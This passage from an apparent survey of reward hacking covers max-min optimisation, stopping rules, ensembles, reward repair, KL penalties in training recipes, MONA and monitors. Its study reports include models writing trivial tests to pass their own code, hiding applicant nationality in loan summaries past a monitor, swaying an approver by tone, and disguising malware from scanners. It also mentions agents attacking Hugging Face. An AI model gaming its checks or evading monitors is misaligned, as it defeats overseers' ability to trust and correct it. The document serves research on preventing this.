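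The result follows from splitting the true reward into two parts. As in the proof of the theorem by Laidlaw and colleagues, let Z and Z̃ be the standardised true and proxy rewards, and let G and G̃ be a new policy's gains in each. Then

Z = rZ̃ + √(1 − r²)·W

where W is the part of the true reward that the proxy fails to capture. Under the base policy, W has an average of 0, a variance of 1 and no correlation with Z̃. The designers know nothing else about it, so the worst true reward is the one with the worst W. Averaging both sides under the new policy gives

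G = rG̃ + √(1 − r²)·E_π[W]

To see how low E_π[W] can go, let D = μ_π/μ_base − 1 be the proportional change in each pair's share of the time. The average of D² under the base policy is the chi-squared divergence χ². Part of this change simply follows the proxy, and that part is G̃·Z̃. The remainder has no correlation with Z̃, and its average square is χ² − G̃². Since W has no correlation with Z̃ either, only the remainder affects E_π[W]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, E_π[W] can fall no lower than −√(χ² − G̃²), so

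G ≥ rG̃ − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − G̃²)

Liu and colleagues derive the same formula in a longer way, using Lagrange multipliers, a standard tool for optimising under constraints. Some true reward with the assumed correlation attains the lowest value, so the correlation alone cannot give a better bound. That reward gives low values to whatever the policy does more often than the proxy reward would justify. Like the older theorem, the result gives no guarantee for behaviour that the base policy never shows.

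This set is less pessimistic than many others used in robust planning. Those often let an imaginary adversary choose the reward in each situation separately, which makes the mathematics easier but allows every situation to be as bad as possible at once. A fixed correlation prevents this, because if the true reward is much worse than the proxy for one kind of behaviour, it can differ only a little from the proxy elsewhere.

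### A tighter bound with the same limit

The theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues also bounds the true gain, and angles make the two bounds easy to compare. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, so let α be the angle whose cosine is r. For r = 0.74 it is about 43 degrees. Let β be the angle between the policy's change in behaviour and the proxy, so that cos β = G̃/√χ². The new bound is then

G ≥ √χ² · cos(α + β)

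The true reward lies at an angle α from the proxy, and the policy has moved in a direction at an angle β from the proxy. In the worst case, the true reward and the policy's movement lie on opposite sides of the proxy, so the angle between them is α + β. If this is below 90 degrees, the true return must rise.

Subtracting the older bound from the new one leaves

√χ² · tan α · (1 − sin(α + β))

which is never negative. The new bound is therefore at least as good everywhere, and the two are equal only when α + β is 90 degrees, where both are zero. (If r = 1, they are also equal, since α is then zero.)

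For a policy at distance √χ² = 1, the new bound can guarantee a gain of up to 0.9 standard deviations if r = 0.9 and 0.5 if r = 0.5, compared with 0.63 and 0.27 for the older bound. In the three-answer example, the older bound gives the max-min policy a minimum true return of 0.75, while the new one gives 0.93, which is exactly what the policy earns.

The new bound ranks the safe policies better, but it doesn't prove that any more policies are safe, because both bounds cross zero at the same point. The assistant whose user ratings had a correlation of 0.5 with the true reward would still have no guaranteed way to improve, because both angles are 60 degrees and add up to 120.

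### Results in the five test settings

Liu and colleagues tested max-min optimisation in the five settings Laidlaw and colleagues used, with five training runs for each method. They again estimated the chi-squared divergence with a discriminator, but trained the discriminator more thoroughly. The table compares their method with the chi-squared occupancy penalty. The worst case is the bound above, measured in standard deviations of the true reward.

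| Setting | True return, base policy | True return, chi-squared penalty | True return, max-min | Worst case, chi-squared penalty | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Epidemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |
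| Tomato grid | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

(Some returns differ from those of Laidlaw and colleagues, most visibly in traffic, so only comparisons within the table are meaningful.)

Max-min optimisation had the better worst case in all five settings and beat the base policy's true return in each. Its true return was higher than the chi-squared penalty's in two settings and lower in three. Mixed results are expected from a method that optimises for the worst case, since the actual true reward is usually not the worst one possible. The comparison also slightly favours the chi-squared penalty, because the researchers tuned it using the true return. They chose r for their own method using worst-case results, which a real designer could do.

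None of the trained policies in the table is guaranteed to improve on the base policy, which scores zero on this scale because it is being compared with itself. A worst case of −268 is much better than −19,600, but it still means that under some true reward with the assumed correlation, the new policy would be 268 standard deviations worse than the base policy. Keeping the base policy is always an option, so a policy that maximised the worst case would score at least zero. Training must therefore have stopped well short of the optimum.

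Some of the improvement came from the discriminator. When Liu and colleagues gave the chi-squared method the same longer discriminator training, its worst case improved from −27.5 to −8.8 for insulin and from −19,600 to −13,500 in traffic. The longer training also made it avoid more of the behaviour that the base policy never shows. The researchers warn that the discriminator found no such behaviour in the epidemic and insulin settings, perhaps because it could not recognise rare events. If so, the worst cases there are worse than the table shows. Their upper bound on the discriminator's error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data.

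The choice of r had a large effect in the tomato grid. For values from 0.2 to 0.6, the true return was between 6.65 and 8.24, above the base policy's 5.96. For 0.1 and for values of 0.7 or more, it was about 1 or less. With a high r, the policy relies too much on the proxy, so poor results are expected. But r = 0.1 is the most cautious setting and should have kept the true return near 5.96, yet the policy reached only 0.13. Its worst case was −1.34, so the fault again lies in the training. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate r, around 0.3 to 0.4, when nothing better is available.

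### Using what designers know about the true reward

The set of all rewards that correlate with the proxy includes many absurd ones, such as a reward that penalises driving at exactly 17 metres per second. Designers usually know more about the true reward than its correlation with the proxy, so Liu and colleagues tested a second version in which the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. For the junction, the features were speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. The weights can't be negative, and the resulting reward must still have correlation r with the proxy. The system plans for the worst weights that meet these conditions.

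In traffic, this version had a worst case of +0.20 over all such weights, compared with −0.06 for ordinary max-min and −0.69 for the chi-squared penalty. In the epidemic, the figures were +0.65, −1.11 and −2.41. The +0.20 and +0.65 were the only positive worst cases in the study, so assuming a simple form for the true reward provided a guarantee that the correlation alone had not.

The guarantee holds only if the list of features is right. The traffic list left out commute time and the epidemic list left out political cost, though both were part of the true reward. When the researchers recalculated the worst case with the true reward's features, the new version's score fell to −0.12 in traffic and −0.17 in the epidemic. It was still the best of the methods in the epidemic, but it no longer guaranteed an improvement.

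Liu and colleagues also sampled 1,000 sets of weights at each of several correlations and compared average results, since the worst case may never occur. Ordinary max-min had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations in both settings, though the version with known features did best at some correlations.

People can also read the worst-case weights. For the max-min policy at the junction, nearly all the weight fell on the distance between cars. A designer who saw this would know to check whether the cars were driving too close together.

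### Stopping before any plausible true reward falls

Max-min reasoning also gives a rule for when to stop training. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the designers know a limit θ on the angle between the directions in which the proxy return and the true return rise fastest. Training should stop at the first step where

[J(π_next, R̃) − J(π_now, R̃)] / ‖μ_next − μ_now‖ < sin θ · ‖R̃‖

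The left-hand side is the proxy gain divided by the straight-line distance between the occupancy measures. On the right, ‖R̃‖ is the rate at which the proxy return rises in its steepest direction.

The reasoning is the same as for the bound with two angles. When training reaches the limits on possible behaviour, it turns away from the proxy's steepest direction by some angle β, and the proxy gain per unit of distance falls to ‖R̃‖·cos β. If β + θ exceeds 90 degrees, which happens exactly when cos β is less than sin θ, at least one true reward within angle θ of the proxy would fall.

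The chatbot with flattering, accurate and rambling answers illustrates the rule. Its proxy and true reward were 60 degrees apart. The proxy return rises by 2.16 per unit of distance while training is replacing rambling answers, but by only 0.71 once they are gone. With θ = 60 degrees, the threshold is 0.87 × 2.16 = 1.87, so training stops once the rambling answers are gone, with a true return of 1.80 instead of 1.00.

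If the designers set θ too small, they lose this protection. With θ = 15 degrees, the threshold is 0.56, so training continues until every answer is flattering, as it does for any θ below about 19 degrees. The paper confirms that in the worst case, too small a θ leads to as large a drop as having no rule. Too large a θ only makes training stop sooner than necessary. The rule also stays safe when the proxy gain per unit of distance doesn't shrink steadily, though training may then stop at a poor point.

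The researchers tested the rule on the same small random environments in which they had measured how often the true return rises and then falls. It prevented every such fall, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss was smaller when θ was small.

A variation on the chatbot example shows where such losses come from. Suppose the chatbot writes greeting cards, so that flattering messages are worth 2, accurate ones −1 and rambling ones 0. This true reward is also 60 degrees from the proxy. Training to the end would raise the true return from 0.80 to 2.00, but the designers can't tell this case from the first one, so the rule stops training when the true return is 0.80. For most true rewards within the limit, the return would have kept rising after that point. The researchers conclude that the rule suits cases where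 avoiding a fall in true return is essential.

Designers also need to estimate θ. The paper suggests using expert judgements of the true reward, or the known accuracy of the method that produced the proxy. A correlation measured on ordinary behaviour can't replace these, because θ gives equal weight to familiar and unfamiliar behaviour. In the three-answer example, the two rewards are 43 degrees apart when answers are weighted by how often the base policy gives them, but 156 degrees apart when all three kinds of answer count equally. Using 43 degrees for θ would greatly overstate how closely the proxy matches the true reward.

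The same paper goes beyond a single training run and finds the max-min policy among all policies. This policy maximises the part of the occupancy measure in the proxy's direction, minus a multiple of the part at right angles to it that grows with tan θ. Dividing the bound from Liu and colleagues by r gives an objective of the same form, G̃ − tan α · √(χ² − G̃²), but Liu and colleagues' objective measures distance from a base policy and gives more weight to rare behaviour.

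### Treating the written reward as evidence

A correlation and an angle both summarise how good the proxy is, but neither accounts for how the designers came to write it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) started from that question in *Inverse Reward Design*. They assumed that designers choose a reward because it leads to good behaviour in the situations they have in mind, so the written reward is evidence about the true one, but only for those situations.

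Suppose a designer tests a delivery robot in a park with paths and lawns, and writes a reward of 0 for each square of path and −1 for each square of grass. The robot then has to cross a park with a pond. The reward for water is 0 because the designer never thought about it. A robot that takes the reward literally will drive through three squares of pond to avoid six squares of grass.

Inverse reward design considers many possible true rewards and asks how likely a designer with each of them would have been to write this proxy. In symbols,

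P(R | R̃) ∝ P(R) · P(R̃ | R)

where P(R̃ | R) is higher if the behaviour that R̃ produces in the test situations does well under R. If grass were really better than path, the proxy would have led to bad routes in the first park, so the designer would probably not have written it. But any value for water would have led to the same routes there. The robot should therefore conclude that grass is worse than path and that it knows nothing about water.

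If the robot considers every value of water from −10 to 10 equally likely, the average is 0, so it would still drive into the pond if it maximised expected reward. A robot that plans for the worst plausible value counts the pond as −30 and the grass as −6, so it goes round the pond. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues demonstrated this cautious planning in small grid worlds, where the new danger was lava that was not in the designer's map.

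The designer's test situations serve the same purpose here as the base policy does in the correlation approach: both show where the proxy can be trusted. The two approaches also have similar drawbacks. If the robot came to a wooden bridge instead of a pond, it would avoid the bridge too. The method is also hard to scale, because judging how likely a designer was to write a given reward requires working out what behaviour other rewards would have produced.

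### Ensembles of reward models

When the reward is learned from human judgements, designers can build the list of possible true rewards by training several reward models on the same judgements, each from a different random starting point. The models' scores should be similar for familiar answers, which the data constrain tightly, and differ for unfamiliar ones. Scoring each answer by the lowest score from any model is a simple form of max-min optimisation.

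Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried this in an experiment modelled on Gao and colleagues' work. Taking the lowest score nearly eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning, it reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented the problem.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because all the models sometimes made the same mistake. If three models score an exploiting answer at 3, 2.5 and −4, taking the lowest score rules it out. But if all three have learned from the same judges that confident answers are good, they might score it at 3, 2.9 and 2.8, and taking the lowest score doesn't help. Models that differed from the start of their pretraining on general text made better ensembles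 than models that differed only in the later training on judgements.

A calculation in Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, shows how quickly shared errors use up the benefit. They consider questions with two possible answers and add up the scores of m equally good models, whose errors are normally distributed and have a correlation of η with one another. These models are together worth as much as

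m / (1 + η(m − 1))

independent ones. With η = 0.5, five models are worth 1.7 independent models, and no number of them is worth more than 2. The formula is about adding scores instead of taking the lowest, but the lowest of several scores can't reveal an error that all the models share either.

Liu and colleagues included an ensemble in their language-model test, where it reached a true return of 16.12. This was slightly above the base policy's 15.97 but below the 16.32 from max-min optimisation and the 16.51 from the chi-squared penalty. They say an ensemble can also supply a better proxy for either method.

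### Marking down unfamiliar answers

A developer can measure directly how unfamiliar an answer is, instead of waiting for several reward models to disagree. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) does this for best-of-n. Its method penalises unpredictable answers, reversing a reinforcement learning technique that encourages a program to explore by rewarding it for reaching situations it can't yet predict.

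It works in three steps:

1. When a reward model reads an answer, its inner layers produce a long list of numbers. The researchers take the numbers from one layer as a fixed target.
2. They train a second, smaller network to predict those numbers from the answer, using typical answers from the language model. This needs questions but no human judgements.
3. When choosing among n answers, they subtract a multiple λ of the prediction error from each answer's proxy score. The prediction error is large for answers unlike those in the training set.

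In the main experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered questions from three test sets. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. The true reward was whether the answer was correct. The second network was trained only on GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for the best n and then for n = 512.

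| Test set | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

With the reward model alone, choosing from more answers eventually made the results worse on all three sets. The penalty removed most of this decline on GSM8K and about half of it on BigBench-Hard. It also raised peak accuracy on these tests.

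As the last column shows, the researchers got better results on the two less familiar sets by ignoring the reward model's score and choosing the most familiar-looking answer. Although a penalty can limit how far selection follows a bad proxy, it can't make the proxy informative about the true reward.

When the second network predicted the output of a random network, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 never rose above 74.9%, compared with 81.0% when it predicted the reward model's inner layers. The measure of familiarity therefore needs to reflect features that the reward model uses. Versions of the second network that predicted their target more accurately did slightly worse, probably because they also predicted unfamiliar answers well and so failed to flag them.

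Yu and colleagues describe a long, wrong answer that the reward model ranked first of 1,000. The penalty dropped it to 996th and raised a short, correct answer to another question from 976th to first. The wrong answer also ignored the required format, so some of the improvement may come from favouring answers that follow the format. That is useful on a test with a fixed format, but it is narrower than recognising exploits in general, and an exploit that looks ordinary would get no penalty.

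### Calibrating the selection with true scores

Sometimes the true reward is available for a limited number of cases. Wang and colleagues use these cases to decide how much to trust each of several scorers, which lets them replace some worst-case assumptions with measurements.

In their main experiment, one of four small language models wrote up to 200 answers to each GSM8K question. Each of the four models then scored every answer by the probability it assigned to that answer, averaged over the answer's tokens, and the final score was a weighted sum of these four scores. The researchers adjusted the weights step by step on 200 questions with known answers to raise the share of correct selections, then tested them on the other 1,119 questions. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers for 20 to 200 candidates.

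| Model that wrote the answers | Single answer | Best version of best-of-n | Calibrated selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

Calibration added 1.4 to 3.4 percentage points of accuracy for the three weaker models and nothing for the strongest. The comparison is demanding because the middle column shows whichever scorer turned out best for each model. With calibration, accuracy also tended to rise more steadily with the number of candidates than it did with ordinary best-of-n.

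A second experiment tested what happens when the proxy is very bad. It paired a model that answers multiple-choice questions about images with an artificial proxy whose accuracy the researchers could set. On its own, the model was right 63.4% of the time, or 66.1% if it always gave its most probable answer. When the proxy was accurate, calibration gave it most of the weight. As the proxy got worse, its weight shrank, and performance fell back towards the model's own level rather than continuing to fall with the proxy's accuracy. Below about 40% accuracy, roughly the rate for random guessing, the calibrated weight became negative, because the proxy was wrong so reliably that its preferences helped to rule answers out. A method that only plans for the worst uses no true scores, so it could not have been used to find this negative weight.

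Calibration also bases the weights on how good the selected answers are, and those are the answers where a proxy's errors do harm. A correlation describes the base policy's ordinary answers instead. However, with up to 200 candidates for each of 200 questions, calibration could use as many as 40,000 true scores. For arithmetic, 200 correct solutions are enough to score every candidate automatically, but for essays or medical advice, someone would have to judge each one.

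## What does caution cost, and do developers rely on it?

Staying close to the base policy keeps unusual good strategies rare along with the exploits, and this costs more the weaker the base policy is. Suppose a model solves a problem in a share p of its attempts, and training raises this share to s. If only success and failure matter, the chi-squared divergence is

χ² = (s − p)²/(p(1 − p))

The table shows what this means for designers who limit the divergence to 1.

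| Success rate, base policy | Highest success rate with χ² ≤ 1 | χ² needed to succeed every time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 1 |
| 10% | 40% | 9 |
| 1% | 11% | 99 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9,999 |

The limit causes a loss this large even if the proxy is perfect, because designers who can't confirm that it is perfect have to keep the limit. Raising the limit to allow rare good solutions would also allow equally rare exploits.

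The epidemic simulation showed a similar cost in practice, since the chi-squared penalty avoided hacking there but achieved little of the possible improvement.

### Correcting the proxy instead

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts from this limitation. A penalty for leaving a poor base policy may cap performance, so the researchers use the base policy only for comparison. Their method, preference-based reward repair, works in rounds:

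1. Train a policy on the current proxy.
2. Show people pairs of trajectories, one from this policy and one from the base policy, and ask which is better.
3. Train a network to add a correction to the original proxy, so that the corrected reward agrees with all the preferences collected so far.
4. Train a new policy on the corrected reward.

If people prefer the base policy's trajectory, the correction could either raise that trajectory's reward or lower the reward of the trajectory it was compared with. The researchers favour lowering the reward, because most known cases of reward hacking involve a proxy that overrates something. They also discourage corrections where the original proxy already ranked the pair correctly. Both biases fade over the rounds, so the method can eventually repair other kinds of error.

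For example, suppose a robot can take any of 100 routes. The proxy ranks route 1 first and route 100 second, but route 100 is really the best and route 1 is poor. The base policy takes route 2, which is really the second best. People compare routes 1 and 2 and prefer route 2, so the correction lowers the reward for route 1. Route 100 now has the highest reward, and the robot takes it. This took one comparison, whereas choosing pairs at random would take 50 on average to include route 1.

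The method can also stop too early. If the corrected proxy had favoured route 50, and route 50 was better than route 2 but worse than route 100, people would have confirmed that it beat the base policy. The robot would have had no reason to try route 100.

The researchers prove that once the policy stops changing between rounds, its true return is at least as high as the base policy's. The theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues has the same threshold, but this result holds however far the policy is from the base policy. The proof instead assumes that people compare every relevant pair of trajectories without error and that the corrected reward fits all their answers.

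In the traffic, epidemic, insulin and tomato settings, reward repair did better than the best divergence penalties from Laidlaw and colleagues. It was also compared with four methods that learn from preferences, with nine runs of each method per setting. In every setting except traffic, repair was significantly better than each of the four in at least one round. Once people's preferences started to come in, none of the four was significantly better than repair in any setting.

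Repair worked about as well when the base policy was an untrained network that acted at random. A penalty for moving away from such a policy would be useless, but random behaviour can still help show what is wrong with the proxy. But the starting proxy has to contain some information about the goal. When a random network replaced the proxy in the tomato setting, repair did not reach near-optimal performance.

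The preferences in these experiments came from a simulation that knew the true reward, so real judges might do worse. The repaired proxies were also not always safe to optimise indefinitely. In the insulin setting, performance eventually deteriorated when the researchers trained new policies for much longer than they had during the repair.

### The KL penalty in published training recipes

Developers increasingly train language models to solve problems through long chains of reasoning, with a program that checks the final answer. Some published recipes for this training leave out the KL penalty, including the influential *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong. *DAPO* argues that the penalty is unnecessary because RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from the original, whereas a model that learns long reasoning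 can change a great deal. It also replaces the reward model, which the researchers consider prone to hacking, with a rule that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for any other.

With this recipe, a 32-billion-parameter model improved from almost 0% to 50% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The researchers added five other techniques one at a time, which raised the score from 30% to 50%, but they did not test the KL penalty separately, so the result does not show how much dropping it helped.

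DAPO still limits each update through clipping. Once a token's probability reaches 1.28 times its value at the start of a round of sampling, raising it further in that round does not improve the training objective. Clipping does not limit the total change across rounds. A token with a probability of 1% could still reach 50% after 16 rounds, because 1.28¹⁶ is about 52.

*UloRL* (2025), a recipe for training models to write very long answers, follows DAPO in removing the KL penalty. But the Kimi team and the REINFORCE++ method both include one, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's reasoning model. Direct preference optimisation also keeps a link to the base policy, since its formula comes from the KL-penalised objective (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024).

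NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) defends keeping a small penalty. The researchers suggest that removing it often suits models that haven't been trained on example answers. But their own 1.5-billion-parameter model could already reason coherently, and they found that the penalty kept its answers varied and its training stable. They also say the penalty reduces overfitting to misleading rewards.

However, their penalty coefficient was only β = 0.0001. For the optimal policy under a KL penalty, one extra point of reward makes an answer e^(1/β), or e^10,000, times as likely relative to the others. Such a weak penalty would do almost nothing to stop a fully optimised policy from hacking its reward. It can still affect training long before the policy is fully optimised, and the researchers found that it could come to dominate the training objective and slow learning.

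They therefore reset the reference policy from time to time, replacing it with a recent copy of the model being trained, mainly when validation scores stopped improving or got worse. The complete recipe improved average results by 14.7% on mathematics and 13.9% on coding. However, NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that, even with resets, gains from the company's ProRL recipe for prolonged training shrank after thousands of steps, and performance then stagnated or began to fall.

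*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another risk of dropping the penalty. Without it, the training objective no longer refers to the base model, so training may cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses abilities it had before. If the reward depends only on arithmetic, for instance, forgetting how to write a clear letter doesn't lower the model's score.

These recipes don't show how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google train their current commercial models. The 2025 DAPO paper says that OpenAI's account of o1 and DeepSeek's report on R1 concealed key training details. The public evidence therefore shows only that some developers have dropped the KL penalty for reasoning and others keep it, partly for reasons unrelated to reward hacking.

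Developers still have reason for caution when a program checks the answers. In their survey of reward hacking in large models, Wang and colleagues point out that a checker gives the same reward for sound reasoning and for a lucky guess with a fabricated explanation. No checker covers everything developers want, so a model trained without a limit on optimisation can exploit whatever the checker leaves out.

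A model that starts near 0% and is supposed to reach 50% can't stay close to its starting behaviour, so a penalty strong enough to make exploits rare would also prevent most of that improvement. Dropping the penalty, as DAPO does, seems reasonable for competition mathematics, since a wrong final answer earns nothing and a fabricated explanation does little harm. It is harder to defend for agents that write software or use the internet, because their checkers miss much more. Developers also want those agents to far exceed their base models, so keeping them close to the base model can't be the only defence against reward hacking.

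### Limiting how far ahead a system optimises

Designers can also restrict optimisation without keeping the policy near its base. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method for hacks that take several steps, such as writing an easy test and then passing it. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages the first step because of the reward that follows later. MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, trains each step only on its own reward:

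r_MONA(s,a) = r_I(s,a) + r_A(s,a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The system can therefore learn long plans, but only from steps whose value the overseer can foresee.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 1, and the code then earns 0.6 on thorough tests and 1 on trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the first step on the total reward, which is 1.6 with thorough tests and 2 with trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA trains that step only on the reward for the tests, which is 1 in both cases, so it creates no incentive to write trivial ones.

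As expected, ordinary training produced trivial tests and a high measured reward, but the code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. MONA led to a lower measured reward and better code. The model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the researchers had instructed it to program badly at first so that training had room to improve it. The experiment therefore demonstrates the mechanism but does not measure how often current models hack their tests.

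In a second experiment, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that cash flow indicated the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its wording. For example, it described the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English instead of Welsh. Its decisions got worse when the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications. With MONA, that change made no difference, and the model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

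MONA does not prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. It could also try to mislead the overseer about the current step.

The approval must not depend on what happens after the action, either. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers calculated the approval by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision and checking the result. The model then learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summary, and reward hacking returned. The more approval depends on outcomes, the closer MONA comes to ordinary reinforcement learning. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) studies this problem.

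MONA also has a drawback, since it can keep a system from learning good actions that its overseer doesn't recognise as good. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move that looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A program trained with MONA would probably not have learned that move, because an overseer would not have approved of it. Such a program can still do better than a human demonstrator, since people can often recognise a good plan that they could not have thought of.

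Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the systems of early 2025 with MONA because those systems could do only limited harm. They recommended better monitoring first, but allowed for earlier use of MONA where developers could not tolerate even rare hidden failures. Their advice to wait was based on the risks at the time, and it looks weaker after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

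### Monitors and better graders

A monitor can stop a system that misbehaves, which limits the consequences without changing the proxy. But if the monitor's output affects the reward, training can teach the system to evade it, as with other detectors. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to make money with malicious software. If a scanner penalises the software, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner can't recognise it.

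Their loan experiment included such a monitor, another language model that read everything the agent wrote and penalised any mention of nationality. The average penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, even while nationality was determining decisions. But the penalty probably did not cause the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed it, so that the agent earned points for using nationality in its summary, and the agent still hid the information. They think the agent already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training. The experiment therefore shows that a monitor can miss hidden information, but not that training against a monitor makes a model hide it.

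Developers can also narrow the gap by improving the checker and the environment around it. The DAPO researchers rewrote 17,000 mathematics problems so that every answer was a whole number, which a program is less likely to misread. NVIDIA ran code in an isolated environment and checked it against all the tests for each problem. When its model began to repeat itself without finishing its answers, NVIDIA added a penalty for that. Neither group measured how much reward hacking these changes prevented.

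| Remedy | What it does | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward repair | Narrows the gap | Significantly better than each of four preference-based methods in 3 of 4 settings |
| Better graders and environments | Narrows the gap | 17,000 problems rewritten for DAPO, with no measurement of hacking |
| Weak KL penalty with resets | Limits optimisation slightly | 14.7% better at mathematics, from NVIDIA's complete recipe |
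| MONA | Limits optimisation to single steps | Nationality, which predicted every correct loan decision, had no effect on decisions |
| Monitoring | Limits the consequences, or narrows the gap if it affects the reward | Penalty below 0.002 while decisions depended on hidden information |

The results measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the remedies. They do suggest combining remedies, since MONA relies on the grader to catch single-step hacks and neither prevents all harm. Limiting the consequences of hacking may also matter beyond the original task. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on apparently harmless shortcuts can later deceive people, and that this behaviour can survive safety training that follows.

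### Moving the base policy step by step

Designers who want large improvements can move away from the base policy in small steps. After each step, the new policy becomes the base policy for the next. If they keep the same proxy, however, the caution gradually disappears. Two fully optimised rounds with a KL penalty give

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(R̃/β) ∝ π_base · exp(2R̃/β)

This is the same as one round with half the penalty. In general, k rounds are the same as one round with a coefficient of β/k. The table shows three rounds for the model that gives failed, good or exploiting answers. It uses β = 1.1, the best coefficient for a single round.

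| Round | Good answers | Exploiting answers | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 49.0% | 0.1% | 0.48 |
| 1 | 69.9% | 0.9% | 0.61 |
| 2 | 80.3% | 6.2% | 0.18 |
| 3 | 64.7% | 30.9% | −2.44 |

New feedback can prevent this, because a small step makes exploits common enough to notice while they are still too rare to do much damage. After the first round, a sample of 1,000 answers would contain about nine that exploit the proxy, and the chance of finding none would be roughly one in 7,000, compared with 37% for the original model. If the designers then corrected the proxy to give these answers −10, the second round would almost eliminate them and raise the true return to 0.86 instead of lowering it to 0.18.

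Designers can also apply the guarantee from Laidlaw and colleagues to successive steps, but they have to measure the correlation again each time. In the same example, one step of chi-squared reweighting changes the correlation between the original proxy and the true reward from 0.74 to −0.72. Almost no failed answers remain after that step, so most of the remaining variation is between good and exploiting answers, which the proxy ranks in the wrong order. The guarantee would not hold for a second step that relied on the old correlation.

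If the designers correct the proxy and confirm a positive correlation before every step, each policy that satisfies the bound is at least as good as the last. But the risk of a mistake grows with each step. If each check has an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving a step, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten steps is about 40%. The guarantee also no longer limits how far the policy can move from the original behaviour, so people eventually have to judge behaviour quite unlike it. Wang and colleagues warn that evaluators and policies that adapt to each other often end up with the same blind spots.

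Experiments give mixed support for resetting the reference policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares resetting with dividing β by the round number. The two methods should in theory produce the same policy in each round, but resetting worked best in practice, followed by gradually reducing β and then by keeping it fixed. The paper suggests that a reset keeps the next round close to the region where the reward model has already proved useful.

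Earlier work cited in *Proof-of-Use* (2025) found that repeated rounds of RLHF can reduce overoptimisation, though each round helps less than the one before. The reward-repair researchers also tried moving the base policy after every round in two of the penalised methods they had compared with their own. Neither method improved substantially, even though both were already collecting new preferences, and reward repair still performed best.
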